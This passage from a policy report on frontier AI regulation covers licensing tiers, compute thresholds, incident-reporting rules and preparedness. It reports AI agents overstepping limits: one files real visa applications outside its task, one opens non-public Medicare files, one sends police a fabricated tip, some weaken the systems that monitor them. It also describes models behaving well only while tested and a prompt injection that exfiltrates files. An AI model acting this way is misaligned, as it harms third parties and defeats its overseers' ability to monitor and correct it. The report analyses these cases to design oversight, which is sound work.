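| 10^24 FLOP | A leak of the weights could irreversibly harm national security | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | The risk of loss of control is too high to allow training | 9.5 months |

A model in the lowest regulated tier would also move up if it scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. This second criterion was meant to catch models that were more capable than expected from the computation used to train them.

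Edouard Harris, the plan's lead author, wrote that these numbers were only examples. The plan let the regulator set its own numbers because the field was changing too fast for a fixed number to stay right for long. The examples still show how strict a regulator might have to be if it followed the plan's method.

#### The breakout calculation

The example's target of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4 translates into a limit on chips. At the outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and with about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds in 18 months, an actor would need a speed of:

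2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A chip that runs at 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second delivers 4 × 10^14, so the actor would need about 1,100 chips. To keep the 18-month margin, the regulator would have to license anyone with more than that.

The margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, the same model takes 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the same 1,100 chips can train it in six months. The regulator could restore the margin by cutting the limit to about 370 chips, then to about 120 a year later, but if it kept cutting, it would soon have to license university departments. The full plan also considers controls on publishing research that makes AI more capable. These might slow the loss of margin, but they would also restrict many scientists who never train a frontier model.

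The regulator could instead keep raising the target to match the current best model, which is far beyond GPT-4. If that model took 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an actor would need about 16,000 chips to match it in 18 months, so the rule would permit roughly 15 times as many unlicensed chips as in the original example. This would protect the leader's margin over everyone else, but it would not keep a fixed dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, out of reach, because the number of chips needed for that ability keeps falling while the permitted number rises.

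#### The tiers applied to current models

An outside estimate puts the computation used for GPT-4 at about twice the example's upper limit of 10^25, although TIME had described that limit as just above what GPT-4 and its closest rivals used. A current frontier model would escape the ban only if its developer had used less than half of GPT-4's computation, which is very unlikely because developers have generally used efficiency gains for larger training runs. Read literally, the tiers would forbid training any of today's leading models.

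The compute thresholds would also miss models that they were meant to cover. If the computation needed for a given ability has halved every eight months since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a new model could match GPT-4 by December 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would put it in the lowest regulated tier. If the computation needed falls tenfold each year, as the IFP report suggests, about 4 × 10^21 FLOP would be enough, and the model would fall below every tier. The exam might catch such a model if the rules required small models to take it.

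A ceiling would therefore become too strict for the largest developers and too loose for everyone else. It would also reward companies for learning to train better models with less computation, and such advances shorten the breakout timeline. A sympathetic reviewer thought 10^27 FLOP was the lowest realistic ceiling. A developer with 100,000 of the example chips would reach that in about nine and a half months, so even this limit would soon affect the leading companies.

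#### ControlAI's three licences

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a similar regulator with a different division of work. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for three licences:

- A training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, where the developer must explain how it will reduce risks and shut down a dangerous system.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second, which must track their hardware and identify their customers.
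- An application licence for each purpose and sector in which a developer wants to use a licensed model.

The training threshold is the level at which the Gladstone example prohibits training outright, but here a developer can get permission. The compute licence would apply much more widely. If its limit refers to peak speed, 100 of the example chips would reach it. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than 16 years to train GPT-4 by its original method, or a little under two years if efficiency had tripled each year for two years. The low limit therefore allows for better algorithms, but it would also require licences for thousands of ordinary computing sites that may never train a large model.

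ControlAI also wants the regulator to ban AI systems that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their environment, or improve other AI systems, regardless of the amount of computation involved. A ban on abilities avoids the weakness of a compute limit, but it is hard to enforce before anyone knows what a model can do. The ban on AI that improves AI could also outlaw ordinary coding assistants at AI companies, depending on how the regulator defines improvement.

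### Who would have decided on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

| Scheme | Who would have decided on Astra's release | Outside check before release |
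|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | OpenAI | Up to 30 days of government access, if OpenAI agreed |
| The Accord | OpenAI | An auditor hired by OpenAI, once it has one |
| California and New York laws | OpenAI, bound by its published framework | None required |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, but the Commission could later restrict the model in Europe | None required |
| OpenAI's June 2026 proposal | OpenAI | A government test with a deadline |
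| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | The US government, if the model failed its tests | A government test |
| UK committee report | A British regulator, for use in Britain | Independent verification of safety claims |
| ControlAI | A US regulator, before training and for each application | Review of the developer's risk plans |
| Gladstone's example tiers | The training ban would have settled it, if Astra used over 10^25 FLOP | No model to check |

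Somebody other than OpenAI could have prevented the release only in the last four rows, and even then might not have done so. A regulator that assessed Astra without restrictions might have refused, while one that assessed the public version might have approved it if the restrictions held up under attack. ControlAI's application licence would let a regulator decide on the two versions separately, for example by allowing only bank security teams to use the full model.

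OpenAI later decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told the British committee that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment". He presented the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. It is fair evidence that a developer can stop itself, but it also shows how much depends on the developer, since British regulators could not have prevented the release.

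### Should governments license frontier models?

Most products reach the market without a licence, and the law deals with harm afterwards. Supporters of licensing argue that acting after the harm is too late when a single failure could kill many people or copies of a model have spread. Anthropic's policy head for Europe, Lord Booth-Smith, told the British committee that the company's Mythos model was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons.

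Those discoveries also help defenders repair their software, so a regulator that delayed a model would delay some protection. Licensing is easier to justify for an ability that mainly helps attackers than for one that helps both sides, unless the regulator can give defenders access first, as the June 2026 order is meant to do.

Leaving these decisions to developers is risky because a company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue while the public bears much of the harm. Developers might still decide well enough, since they understand their models better than any official, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that commercial pressure does not always determine what they do. But even OpenAI's proposal, which Khan quotes, would have democratic processes rather than a single company settle how fast AI advances.

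#### What tests can show

Taking the decision away from developers only helps if a regulator can recognise a dangerous model. Tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. The Gladstone plan itself warned that tests could not cover everything or predict new abilities.

Even a reliable test leaves much uncertainty about rare failures. If a model behaves safely in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of such cases, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing all 300. With a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. Testers can run more trials to rule out lower failure rates, but the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use.

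That assumption fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. The full Gladstone plan warned that a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. More trials would then only show how the model behaves when observed. Companies can also distort the results by choosing easy tests if they are allowed to choose their own. Separate testers who keep changing the details would make this harder for developers, though a sufficiently capable model might still notice that it was being tested.

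Supporters can answer that the developer should have to prove safety. ControlAI would forbid a system unless its developer could make a robust case that it was predictable and controllable, and the British committee wants safety evidence before release. Doubt about a model's safety would then count against the company that creates the risk. But if nobody knows how to prove that people can control a model, the regulator must either refuse every advanced model or accept weak evidence. Testing gives licensing a firmer basis for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because a tester can see whether an attack worked.

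A regulator deciding whether to approve training has even less evidence, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. It has to judge from the planned computation, the developer's security and the behaviour of earlier models. It could, however, check whether the company has a secure place to train and a working way to shut the system down, which matters more before training than after.

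#### Capture by large companies

A regulator may come to serve the companies it regulates. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would develop its test methods with the developers it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. ControlAI's regulator could charge fees to the companies it licenses, like the agency that approves medicines. The fees would pay for specialists, but they would also make the regulator's budget depend on the industry.

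Expensive tests can also shut out competitors. TechRadar notes that a company with billions of dollars can absorb the cost of independent testing much more easily than a small one. A high threshold would spare small companies, at least until they tried to build a frontier model. The lowest regulated tier in the example is low enough to burden them, because a company with 100 of the example chips would reach it in about a month.

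The government could reduce both problems by running and funding the tests itself. Khan thinks this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. It would require a far larger budget than the American unit has now, and the unit would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

#### The cost in competitiveness

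The full Gladstone plan accepted that its rules would slow some companies down, but argued that they would not affect most AI work and that developers were moving fast partly by imposing risks on everyone else. It also argued that stronger security would help American companies compete, because a rival who steals a model gains more from American research than one who has to repeat it.

Requiring a license before release would slow a developer's technical progress less than requiring one before training. A 30-day review before release would delay customers by a month, but the developer could use its chips to train the next model in the meantime, so its technical lead would shrink by much less. If it had to wait 30 days for permission to train, and had no other work for those chips, it could lose most of a month from the eight-month lead over China that the IFP report estimates. A ban would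 set developers back further, and foreign developers would not have to obey it. However, a developer that needs approval only before release could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

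## Reporting AI incidents to government

Under incident reporting, developers tell an authority when an AI system causes harm or breaks out of its limits. This can reveal some failures inside a company that a regulator might never hear about if it only approved releases. A report comes too late to prevent the failure it describes, but it can help other companies avoid the same one.

### What counts as an incident

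*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone is harmed.

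One case from Anthropic shows how the two definitions differ. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. If the applications did no harm, the case is a near miss under the 2025 definition. Under the federal guidance it is probably a full incident, because the model acted outside its assigned task.

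The guidance uses "near miss" for an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, a firewall might block an agent's attempt to contact an outside website.

A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to an incident, such as a test machine that engineers mistakenly connected to the internet. It exists even if no agent ever uses the connection. A dangerous test result is evidence of what a model can do. If a model in a sealed laboratory gives working instructions for making a virus, the test went as planned and no incident occurred, but the government may need to know at once.

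Companies have had a separate channel for some of this information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It was unclear how much they used this channel.

The federal definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker caused. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent that reads the page emails him a customer's files, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions, so this is only a cybersecurity incident. A duty to report only control incidents would therefore miss much of weaponization. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident,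 while an AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent that breaks into another company's network unprompted causes both.

### Five choices in any scheme

Legislators must decide what companies have to report. A rule limited to deaths produces few reports, and only after people have died. Including near misses gives earlier warning but creates more work.

Governments must also decide who reports incidents. Developers hold the records of what an AI agent did, but a victim may notice the harm first. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

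The right deadline for an incident report depends on how the recipient will use it. A victim may need to change its passwords within hours, while someone writing a safety standard needs a finished investigation. A scheme can serve both by requiring a short first notice and a fuller report later.

An emergency office that receives incident reports can alert hospitals or the police, and a technical agency can better understand what the model did. Companies may tell either of them more than they would tell an authority that can fine them.

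Finally, the law must set out what the recipient of a report can do, from publishing statistics to ordering a company to suspend a service. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, criticises the European rules because they do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons across the industry.

### The rules compared

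| Scheme | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
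| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU fundamental-rights law | Act: "without undue delay"; code: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
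| UK committee report | Incidents and near misses | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | Recommendation |
| Emil Michael's protocol | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | "Immediately", according to the Super Intelligence Force | US government | None announced | In development |

California's reporting triggers are narrow. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a summary by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists four kinds of reportable event, two of which require death or injury. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large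 developers must also send the state summaries, normally every quarter, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour rule with the tiered deadlines in California and Europe. The European code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but companies that have not signed it are still bound by the underlying duty in the AI Act.

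The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

According to *AI incident reporting a regulatory review*, China's interim rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, take corrective measures such as retraining the model, and tell the authorities. These rules would not obviously apply to an agent that breaks into a computer without producing any banned text.

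#### Proposals to widen the duty

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British law. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee that companies disclose incidents. According to Society for Computers & Law, it wants mandatory reporting to include near misses.

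In California, a four-person panel convened by Governor Newsom published its advice on the same day as the British committee. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel wants to cut the 15-day reporting limit to 48 hours and have companies report more kinds of incident. These proposals go well beyond the state's commissioned report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). That report recommended incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but many of the 2026 incidents began in tests.

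The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override state law on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*. The bill has no clause making this override depend on its new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the override could survive, leaving companies with no state or federal duty to report.

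#### The federal protocol

The Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies report incidents before it had a system for receiving the reports. After the visa case, it called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no stated way to check compliance and no penalties. At its first formal meeting, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, to design a reporting process. Stan reports that the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards).

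A task force's statement does not create a legal duty. Days later, Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), which suggests he did not think a general requirement existed yet. Officials can still apply pressure by other means. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael threatened to use export controls against uncooperative companies. CNA says he reported progress on national reporting standards on 12 November, but the Force had not published a protocol by 4 December.

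In the meantime, companies can follow the October guidance. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should meet any existing legal duty to report cyberattacks and voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the Commerce Department's testing unit and the National Security Agency.

The AI Observatory and preparedness groups proposed in the Gladstone plan would need reports from companies, but the plan's summary sets no trigger or deadline for reporting.

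### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied. It gives the earliest and latest possible dates, because the deadline depends on which day in August OpenAI found out.

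| Rule | Time allowed | Due if discovered on 1 August | Due if discovered on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours | 3 August | 2 September |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

A notice on 10 September would have missed the first three deadlines no matter when OpenAI discovered the incident. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

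However, these deadlines probably did not apply. SB 53 was in force and covers models in internal use and injuries outside California, but nobody is known to have died or been hurt. Opening the files would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to GovAI, California officials said even the much larger attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. New York's law had not taken effect, and its similar triggers would probably have excluded the case too.

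It is less clear whether European rules would require a report. Under the code, companies should track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including testing, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not limit physical harm to Europe. But reading Australian files does not clearly cause any of the harms in that definition, and the rights it covers are those under EU law. The Commission would have an even weaker claim to a report if the model was never on the European market. Companies may still choose to report doubtful cases, as OpenAI did when it notified the EU about Hugging Face.

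The British proposal would be more likely to cover the breach, because it includes near misses and applies during development. Parliament would have to decide whether an American company must report harm in Australia. The US task force did not demand immediate disclosure until October, a month after OpenAI had told Australia. Michael's protocol could cover such tests in future, but whether it would apply abroad is undecided.

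Even if one of these laws had applied, the developer would have reported to authorities in California, New York or the EU. None of the laws requires a developer to warn a foreign agency whose files its AI agent has opened. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is better on this point because it treats coordinating with affected parties as a separate practice from notifying the government.

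Governments could also share incident reports with each other. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* describes a plan that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed to other leaders in October. Interested countries would agree on common categories of incident, then work out how to exchange information securely. Wong noted that businesses and governments using AI also encounter failures that reveal serious risks but that existing rules may not require anyone to report.

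### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. They have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else saw, because the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

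The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint programme of government and industry, reported that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team studied safety data but also brought in new equipment and training, so incident reporting explains only part of the drop.

The comparison is limited because airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft, while each AI developer builds its own models and changes them often. A NIST workshop, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, found that investigators may struggle to reproduce an AI incident because a system can respond differently under similar conditions. Some lessons would still apply to other developers. For example, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, and another developer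 could check for that error without knowing anything about Anthropic's model.

Cybersecurity shows why pooling reports helps. SC Media's *One report, many missions* gives the example of a company that sees odd logins, another that finds malicious software and a third whose operations fail. The events look isolated until somebody compares them.

An agency that receives incident reports from several AI developers can be much more likely than any one developer to spot a pattern in rare failures, provided the developers recognise and report them. Suppose five developers each suffer a certain failure about once every ten months, independently and at random. In six months, each can expect 0.6 failures, so the chance that a particular developer sees at least two is 1 − e^−0.6 × (1 + 0.6), or about 12%. The agency can expect three failures across all five developers, so its chance of seeing at least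 two is 1 − e^−3 × (1 + 3), or about 80%.

Cybersecurity laws have not yet produced good measurements of how much incident reporting helps. In 2022, Congress passed an act requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says that the final rule was still pending four years later, after industry and Congress had objected that it would cover too wide a range of companies. AI legislation could face similar delays if legislators leave the main definitions to a later rule.

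### Objections to mandatory reporting

#### Companies will report too little

A company that reports an incident may lose customers and give evidence to people who want to sue it. OpenAI faces this problem in California. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general's lawsuit there alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to CNA, companies disclosed many of the 2026 breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them.

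A legal duty to report does not guarantee reports. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospital reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm done to Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise they should report an event. Rules for AI therefore need clear examples of what to report, as well as penalties. Employees who are protected from retaliation can also reveal what managers leave out.

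GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. The protection has to be limited, or a careless company could escape responsibility by filing a report. One possible limit is to exclude accidents and crimes from protection, as aviation does.

The Super Intelligence Force has moved towards liability relief, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report relaying Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. Relief for victims would encourage them to report attacks, but it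 would do little to get developers to report attacks by their own agents.

#### Companies will report too much

A duty to report every near miss could produce so many reports that officials might easily overlook the few that matter. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in ten thousand hit a security barrier, it would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year.

Severity levels would reduce the reporting burden. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make reports mandatory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses. But under that rule, reporting the Medicare breach might have remained voluntary. A better rule would require companies to report promptly whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, and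 to summarize blocked attempts periodically. The agencies have deferred a common severity score, so for now each company decides what counts as "significant".

#### Disclosure will help attackers

A detailed incident report can show criminals how to repeat an attack. That risk is a good reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to withhold the report from the government. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and under the federal guidance, companies should publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate. A company can tell the victim and the authorities, fix the weakness, and then publish.

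Secrecy can also leave other developers unaware that they may have the same weakness. The recipient can send them a technical warning without naming the company that reported it. The recipient's files would need the same protection from spies as reports on training runs.

#### Nobody can report what nobody detects

Most of the 84-day delay in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found out 44 to 74 days after the breach, so even an immediate report would have reached Australia at least six weeks late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, mentions similar cases. An Anthropic model's fabricated tip to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

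Reporting rules therefore need to require developers to look for incidents. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer. The NIST workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks and user accounts may miss unauthorised actions by agents, so developers would also need better records of what their agents do.

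Victims can detect some incidents that developers miss. TechRadar advises organisations to keep their own logs where agents can't reach them, because agents have weakened the systems that monitor them. The federal guidance calls for developers to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them.

If the reporting period starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company also has some reason not to look very hard. Legislators could instead start the period when a reasonably careful developer should have discovered the incident. Investigators would then have to establish what proper monitoring would have shown, which they can do only if the company has kept the relevant records.

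## Safety research, warning signs and response plans

An incident report helps only if the officials who receive it can judge how serious it is and know what to do next. This capacity is called preparedness, and a government builds it before a crisis by training people, choosing signs to watch for and practising plans. A government can be prepared without having the legal power to act, or have the power without being prepared. For example, an office might trace an attack on hospitals to one company's AI agents within an hour but have no authority to make the company switch them off, while a president with that authority could spend a day finding out which data centre to call.

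Harris and colleagues made preparedness the second of the Gladstone plan's five lines of effort. They thought some parts of the US government understood advanced AI much better than others, and wanted training to close the gap. An official who oversees power grids should recognise that an AI agent might have caused a strange failure, but would not need to know how to train a model.

### Research and standards

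Response plans can use only the safety methods that research has already produced. Harris and colleagues argued that investment in AI's abilities was growing faster than the safeguards, so frontier companies might be unable to make their systems safe. Under the plan's third line of effort, they wanted the government to fund research that includes alignment methods that would still work on AGI. Having people check a model's answers, for example, might not work on AGI, because it requires people to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

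Standards turn research results into rules that developers can follow and auditors can check. If researchers found that a way of monitoring agents caught 99% of unauthorised actions, a standard could make that rate the minimum.

The government would also have to decide who may see the research it funds. Scientists could publish a method for examining a model's internal workings, so that others could find flaws in the method. They might share a technique for removing safeguards with vetted laboratories only. A test that uses real weapons designs would have to be classified. Each restriction leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. The plan's summary doesn't specify how to divide the money between open and secret work.

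*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, describes the 2025 White House plan's research programme. The Commerce Department's testing unit (called CAISI until its recent change of name) is to work with two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, to study how models reach their answers, how to keep control of AI systems and how to make them harder to manipulate.

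IFP would let the unit contract directly with frontier companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. This could help a team that competes with product developers for chips, but taxpayers might fund work that the company would have done anyway. Some safety research also makes AI more useful. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, so the research might speed up the race that worried Harris and colleagues.

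### Warning indicators

"Indications and warnings" is a term from military intelligence. Analysts list in advance the signs that would precede an attack, such as troops moving towards a border, and assign each one a level of alarm. Officials then have less to argue about when the signs appear. Harris and colleagues wanted a similar framework for incidents involving advanced AI, but their summary does not list any signs or levels.

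IFP divides this work between agencies. Intelligence analysts would use raw intercepts and informants' reports to warn senior officials when Chinese AI development posed an imminent risk. CAISI would write guidelines containing "if-then" commitments for American companies. Under these, a model that reached a certain level of ability or risk would trigger a safety measure or a decision about its release.

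An invented example shows how officials could set a threshold. Suppose they measure a model's hacking ability by the longest attack it completes half the time, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. Suppose also that they expect serious danger to hospitals once anyone can download a model that completes 40-hour attacks. Repairing the hospitals' weakest systems would take 13 months.

IFP estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so the repairs must start five months before the best closed model reaches 40 hours. It also estimates that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. If that holds for this measure, the best closed model will be at 20 hours when the repairs have to start.

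| Level | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A closed model completes 10-hour attacks | Test new models monthly; list the hospitals' weakest systems |
| Warning | A closed model completes 20-hour attacks | Start the 13-month repair programme |
| Emergency | An open-weight model completes 40-hour attacks | Disconnect any system that still needs repair |

The threshold could give too little warning if the estimates behind it are wrong. If hacking ability doubled every three months, open-weight models would reach 40 hours in the 11 months after the warning, two months before the repairs were finished. If instead open-weight models were only four months behind, as Mozilla's estimate suggests, they would reach 40 hours in nine months. To allow for that shorter gap, officials would have to start the repairs when the best closed model reached about 11.5 hours (40 ÷ 2^(9/5)).

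An earlier threshold causes more false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if it leads a hospital to repair software that needed repair anyway, but one that leads a hospital to disconnect its systems could hurt patients.

Signs of loss of control are harder to interpret. Officials could count the unauthorised actions agents take per million tasks, but a falling count might mean either that agents behave better or hide their actions better. Officials would need a second measure, such as how many planted violations the monitoring system catches.

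The most ambitious trigger in the IFP report concerns automated AI research. If this automation crossed an agreed risk threshold, companies and the government would consider moving researchers and computing power into safety work, defences and new products. IFP wants both to plan now for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI abilities, even if they later depart from the guidelines. It does not claim that today's automation justifies moving those resources.

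### Contingency plans and exercises

According to Egan and colleagues, the White House plan tells agencies to add AI to the playbooks that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes for responding to cyberattacks. It also calls for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about AI threats. Egan and colleagues want AI companies to help update the playbooks and join the centre, because these companies will often notice an incident first.

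They also found that the plan improves the flow of information but does not explain what happens when officials learn that current policy is dangerously inadequate. They therefore propose separate policy playbooks. An incident playbook covers steps such as isolating an infected network, while a policy playbook would list the laws the government could use against a new risk and the people who must hear about it before anyone decides what to do. A working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would write these playbooks and report to Congress every quarter.

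The argument for writing response plans early is that federal rules typically take two to three years to complete. Officials spent 180 days preparing the White House plan, and in that time the length of the software tasks AI models could complete nearly tripled.

CISA has held two exercises on AI incidents. The first, in June 2024, was a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a simulated emergency. The FBI, the National Security Agency and other agencies took part alongside companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers. CISA held the second that September and used both to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI cybersecurity incidents.

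The playbook is a practical result of the exercises, but it does not show that the participants would cope better in a real emergency. Both exercises also took place long before the agent breakouts of 2026. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises that include non-profit groups, and suggest that the government test AI companies' readiness much as regulators stress-test banks.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a real emergency on 22 October 2026, when governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. An agency can take its own sites offline without any power over AI developers, but it needs to know which of them use PHP, who may shut them down and how the public will get services in the meantime. Officials can settle all of this in advance without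 predicting the particular flaw.

Britain is also creating a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the October budget gave the unit £40 million.

### Resilience

IFP defines resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. Better defences would let a government tolerate more capable models before it had to consider slowing their development.

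IFP proposes a three-year national cybersecurity effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software, with free AI tools and computing power for the people who defend critical infrastructure. A second project would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. This would remove whole classes of flaws at once instead of one at a time.

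Biological defences take longer to build. IFP argues that attackers mainly lack knowledge and laboratory skill, which AI may supply, while defenders mainly lack factories and equipment, which AI cannot supply as quickly. It acknowledges that AI had no statistically significant measured effect on novices' ability to make biological weapons as of mid-2025. Its proposals include:

- a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders;
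- $80 million a year for genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics, to detect new pathogens early;
- reserves of respirators and medicines, and factories that stand ready to make more.

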